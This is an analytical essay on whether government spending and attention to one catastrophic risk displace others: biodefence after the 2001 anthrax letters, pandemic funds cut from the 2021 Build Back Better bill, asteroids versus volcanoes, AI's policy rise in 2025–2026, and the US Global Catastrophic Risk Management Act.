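In autumn 2001, weeks after the 11 September attacks, someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. US civilian spending on biodefence (protection against biological attack) rose from $414 million in 2001 to about $7.6 billion in 2005. Much of the research money went to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

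In March 2005 the journal *Science* published an open letter in which 758 microbiologists, led by Richard Ebright of Rutgers University, said that this money had come at the expense of other research. They compared grants awarded in 1996–2000 with grants awarded from 2001 to January 2005. Those mentioning the main bioweapons agents had risen from 33 to 497. Grants on harmless "model" microbes had fallen from 490 to 289, and grants on other disease-causing microbes from 627 to 457. If biodefence caused the whole fall, the displacement rate was

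$$\frac{(490-289)+(627-457)}{497-33} = \frac{371}{464} \approx 0.8$$

In *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005), NIAID rejected both the numbers and the conclusion. It pointed out that the second period was eight months shorter than the first. Converting the counts to yearly averages is enough alone to lower the displacement rate to about 0.47. The letter it was answering had also counted only grants that went through four review panels, although by 2004 thirty panels were reviewing applications in bacterial physiology. Before 2003, the general microbiology budget had paid for work on anthrax and plague, so when biodefence took over those projects, it freed general money for other microbes.

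NIAID's own figures show what happened to the rest of its research:

| | 2000 | 2003 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biodefence budget | $33 million | $1,162 million | $1,658 million |
| Budget for everything else | $1,744 million | $2,445 million | $2,646 million |
| Biodefence research grants | 82 | 491 | 887 |
| Other research grants | 3,168 | 3,478 | 3,280 |

NIAID's budget for work other than biodefence grew by 52% in five years, about as fast as all NIH spending outside biodefence, which grew by 50%. If biodefence had been taking money from NIAID's other work, one would expect that work's budget to have grown more slowly.

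The last two columns give the microbiologists' case more support. Between 2003 and 2005 NIAID gained 396 biodefence grants and lost 198 others, or one lost for every two gained, if the new grants displaced the old. NIAID blamed inflation and a flat budget. This is plausible, because annual growth in NIH spending outside biodefence had slowed from 15% in 2001 to under 2% in 2005, which would have put pressure on ordinary grants even if the anthrax letters had never been sent. But spending outside biodefence also includes AIDS and immunology, so basic bacteriology could have lost money while the total grew. In *Biodefense spending by the numbers*, written for *The Scientist*, Miller presented both sides' data and concluded that it was "certainly not a clear picture".

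NIAID's main argument was that the money was new. The Bush administration had decided to spend about $1.5 billion a year on biodefence research, and if NIH hadn't received it, the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security would have. That can't be tested, but Congress probably wouldn't have responded to the anthrax letters by spending $1.5 billion on the physiology of harmless bacteria.

The microbiologists also complained that investigators, as well as money, were leaving their field, and NIAID's answer to this was less convincing. It replied that scientists have always moved towards new questions and that they still add to general knowledge about infection. This more or less concedes that investigators were leaving. They are slow to replace, because training a new bacteriologist takes years even if a new budget can pay for grants immediately.

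Some critics thought that one kind of pandemic threat was displacing another. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Balancing Public Health and Bioterrorism Defenses* (2005) reprints a letter in which the lawyer David Fidler wrote that billions for anthrax and tularaemia wouldn't help if bird flu became a pandemic. But NIAID's biodefence money also paid for research on influenza, SARS and drug-resistant tuberculosis, and funding for tuberculosis doubled between 2000 and 2004. *Lung Infection* reports that NIH spent $287 million on lung infections in 2004 and $1.63 billion on biodefence. Those priorities are strange if judged by current deaths, but the difference doesn't show that lung research would have received more without biodefence.

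### Pandemic money in the 2021 spending bill

In 2021, President Biden's Build Back Better bill addressed two of the risks, combining climate measures and money for pandemic preparedness with childcare, health insurance and much else. The administration first proposed $30 billion for preparedness. Then, in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Call by Office of Science and Technology Policy Director* (2021), Biden's science adviser, Eric Lander, presented a $65.3 billion plan lasting seven to ten years and asked for at least $15 billion of it to come from the bill.

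The House's first version met that request. But the Democrats needed the vote of Senator Joe Manchin, who wanted a package of about $1.5 trillion, and by November they had halved the total.

| | First House version | Revised version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole package | $3.5 trillion | $1.75 trillion | −50% |
| Climate | $617 billion | $555 billion | −10% |
| Public health infrastructure | $36 billion | $16.2 billion | −55% |
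| Pandemic preparedness | $15.8 billion | $3 billion | −81% |

The health figures come from KFF's *Public Health Infrastructure and Pandemic Preparedness Provisions in the Build Back Better* (2021). The first climate figure is the sum of three lines in a 2021 presentation by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), which campaigns against deficits. The second is from CRFB's *What's in the Latest Build Back Better Framework?* and may cover slightly different programmes. Fortune (2022) gives $555 billion for the original plan as well, which would mean that climate funding was not cut.

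Opponents of the bill noticed the contrast. Fox News' *Biden's Build Back Better plan calls for 185 times more spending* compared the climate money with the $3 billion for pandemics. By the figures above, the first version of the bill had 39 times as much for climate as for pandemics.

Climate funding didn't rise, so it didn't displace other spending in the ordinary sense. But if every item had been cut by half, climate would have received about $309 billion and pandemic preparedness $7.9 billion. Climate instead received $246 billion more than that, and preparedness $4.9 billion less. Even if protecting climate funding caused the whole preparedness shortfall, that shortfall would cover only 2% of climate's extra $246 billion. Nearly all the rest had to come from larger items such as childcare and paid leave.

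The cap can't fully explain the loss either. Restoring the missing $12.8 billion would have taken 0.7% of the smaller package. In August, when the package was still worth $3.5 trillion, Democrats were already considering cutting preparedness to as little as $5 billion, according to The Hill's *Democrats consider scaling back new funds to fight next pandemic*.

Pandemic preparedness seems to have lost mainly because few people were fighting for it. Representative Ritchie Torres gave this explanation in The Hill's *Critics say Congress falling short on pandemic preparedness*, saying it had less organised advocacy than other issues and wasn't as "sexy" as climate change. One of its most visible lobbying groups, Guarding Against Pandemics, depended on Sam Bankman-Fried's money. Preparedness was also easy for people with no stake in it to forget. CRFB's own $1.5 trillion package kept $300 billion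 for climate and had no line for pandemics.

Pandemic preparedness competed most closely with other health programmes for funding. The revised bill kept $3.37 billion to train doctors at community health centres, more than it provided for pandemic preparedness in total. Trainee doctors are useful every year, and the clinics that employ them are familiar to their representatives in Congress.

Manchin rejected the revised bill that December. The Inflation Reduction Act, which replaced it in August 2022, included $369 billion for climate, as Partners In Health's *What You Need to Know about the Inflation Reduction Act* reports. It included no programme to prepare for future pandemics.

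The Week's *A lack of pandemic funding means 'playing with an infectious disease fire'* reports that in March 2022 Congress dropped $15 billion for COVID-19 from a $1.5 trillion spending package that kept $13.6 billion in aid for Ukraine. The COVID-19 money was dropped because House Democrats objected to paying for it with aid already promised to their states. The similar sums make this look even more like a case of displacement, but the package had originally included both.

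After that, preparedness mostly had to rely on the annual spending bills. One of these, in March 2024, added $65 million for the agency that develops emergency vaccines and drugs, $15 million for the national stockpile and $10 million for supply chains, according to Axios (2024). Together, these increases equal about 0.7% of the $12.8 billion that preparedness lost in 2021.

### Asteroids get a programme, volcanoes mostly don't

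Writing in *Nature* in 2022, the volcanologist Michael Cassidy and the risk researcher Lara Mani compared preparations for asteroids and large eruptions. They put the chance of a magnitude 7 eruption this century at about one in six. The last one, Tambora in 1815, killed tens of thousands of people in Indonesia and ruined harvests as far away as Europe and New England. Cassidy and Mani estimated that eruptions this large were hundreds of times more likely than asteroid and comet impacts of similar severity. Yet NASA had just spent over $300 million on one mission to knock an asteroid off course, and no country had a comparable programme for the global effects of an eruption.

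The US Geological Survey spends a few tens of millions of dollars a year monitoring American volcanoes. That helps warn people who live nearby, but it doesn't provide a way to feed the world if an eruption blocks too much sunlight for a summer.

Part of the gap between spending on asteroids and on volcanoes is reasonable, because engineers can deflect an asteroid but nobody knows how to stop a large eruption. Astronomers are also confident that the risk from asteroids is low partly because NASA funded searches that have found nearly all the biggest ones near Earth. Neither point justifies spending so little on food reserves or on monitoring volcanoes in poorer countries. Ord puts the existential risk from supervolcanoes at 100 times that from asteroids.

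Political attention to asteroids and volcanoes doesn't match the risks they pose, but spending on one doesn't take money from the other. NASA and the Geological Survey get their budgets from different subcommittees of Congress, each with its own limit. If Congress cancelled the asteroid programme, the money would be much more likely to go to another space mission than to volcano monitoring. The separate budgets also protect volcano monitoring from being cut to fund asteroid work, but it still competes with national parks for money.

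### AI's rise in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 AI was on every major government's agenda, and climate, pandemic and nuclear policy were all facing setbacks in Washington. If attention to AI caused these setbacks, they should have started after that attention grew and occurred under governments of different parties.

The American record fits a change of party much better than a trade-off between risks. On the day he took office in January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States out of the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization, and revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which included safety-testing rules. He had also left the Paris agreement in his first term and begun to leave the World Health Organization in 2020, when hardly any politician was talking about AI. In 2025 AI was rising up the agenda largely as an industry to promote, so policy on AI *risk* was weakening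 along with policy on climate and pandemics.

There were also disputes within pandemic policy. The administration's 2026 budget proposed cutting NIH by about 40%, according to Fierce Biotech's *300-plus NIH staffers demand director reverse funding and workforce cuts*, though Congress kept its funding roughly level. In August 2025 the health department began winding down nearly $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, which its secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., distrusted. In a letter on behalf of 40 organisations, the American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) complained that officials had suspended dozens of infectious disease grants under an executive order about dangerous biological research. The order was meant to stop laboratories from causing a pandemic, so this was a conflict between two ways of reducing the same risk and did not involve AI.

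The timing is clearest for the end of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. In 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT appeared, the two countries used the only extension the treaty allowed, which set its expiry for February 2026. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 during the war in Ukraine, and Trump wanted any new agreement to include China. Officials busy with AI may have had less time to work on a replacement, but there were already enough obstacles to explain why there wasn't one.

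Britain has openly traded some risks off against others. In February 2025 the Labour government said it would cut foreign aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027 to pay for more defence spending. Aid pays for climate projects and disease control in poorer countries, so both were likely to lose funding. The money went to the defence budget, which includes Britain's nuclear weapons, and not to AI. A few months later the government promised £1 billion for laboratories that study animal diseases, so it was increasing biosecurity funding at home while cutting it abroad.

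At the United Nations the risks mostly have separate forums, which reduces competition for time. In December 2024 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, and in August 2025 it created another on AI, along with a yearly dialogue between governments. Between those dates, members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement. Starting a panel is cheap, but the panels may still compete for staff. The UN was cutting its budget when it created them because members, above all the United States, hadn't paid what they owed.

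Parliamentary speeches suggest a limit on how much attention AI could have taken from other existential risks. In the 33 parliaments that Chueri and Törnberg studied, the share of speeches mentioning AI rose by 0.64 percentage points between 2023 and 2026. Even if every additional speech had replaced one on another existential risk, AI would have displaced fewer than 7 of every 1,000 speeches. A loss of that size would noticeably reduce the attention given to asteroids or bioweapons, but probably not to climate change.

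Warnings about AI grew much louder in the second half of 2026, after all of these decisions, so the earlier record may not predict what happens next. Committee hearings would be a better test. The science committee of the US House of Representatives covers AI, climate research and asteroids, and can hold only a limited number of hearings. Researchers could check whether it holds fewer hearings on climate research and asteroids in months when it holds more on AI, comparing only months when the same party controls the committee.

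### Putting the risks in one assessment

Congress has tried to make the government consider these risks together. In 2022 Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, proposed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, and Congress passed it that December as part of the annual defence bill. The Act requires the homeland security department and its emergency agency, FEMA, to assess the global catastrophic and existential risks of the next 30 years and to repeat the assessment every ten years. They must also plan how to meet people's basic needs in a catastrophe, and test the plan in an exercise.

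The research organisation RAND published the first assessment in October 2024. It covered AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe pandemics, supervolcanoes, and sudden and severe climate change. RAND judged that the overall risk had been growing and would probably keep growing over the next decade. The natural hazards were about as dangerous as ever, so the growth came from the risks that people create or make worse. RAND was especially uncertain about AI.

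Assessing risks jointly could make competition between them worse, since a budget office that sees six risks side by side can pick which ones to cut funding for. But it can also reveal shared remedies. Nuclear war, a supervolcano and a large asteroid could all ruin harvests by blocking sunlight, so one plan for feeding people would help with all three. An agency that considers only its own hazard is unlikely to pay for such a plan.

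There is no public sign that the assessment has changed any funding. The Act provided no new funds to reduce the risks, and RAND's report came out about a week before a presidential election. The new administration then talked of abolishing FEMA, one of the two bodies responsible for the plan.

Britain has published a national register of risks since 2008, and for years pandemic influenza was among the most serious risks on it. The country was still badly prepared for COVID-19, and in 2024 the official inquiry concluded that the government had planned for the wrong pandemic.
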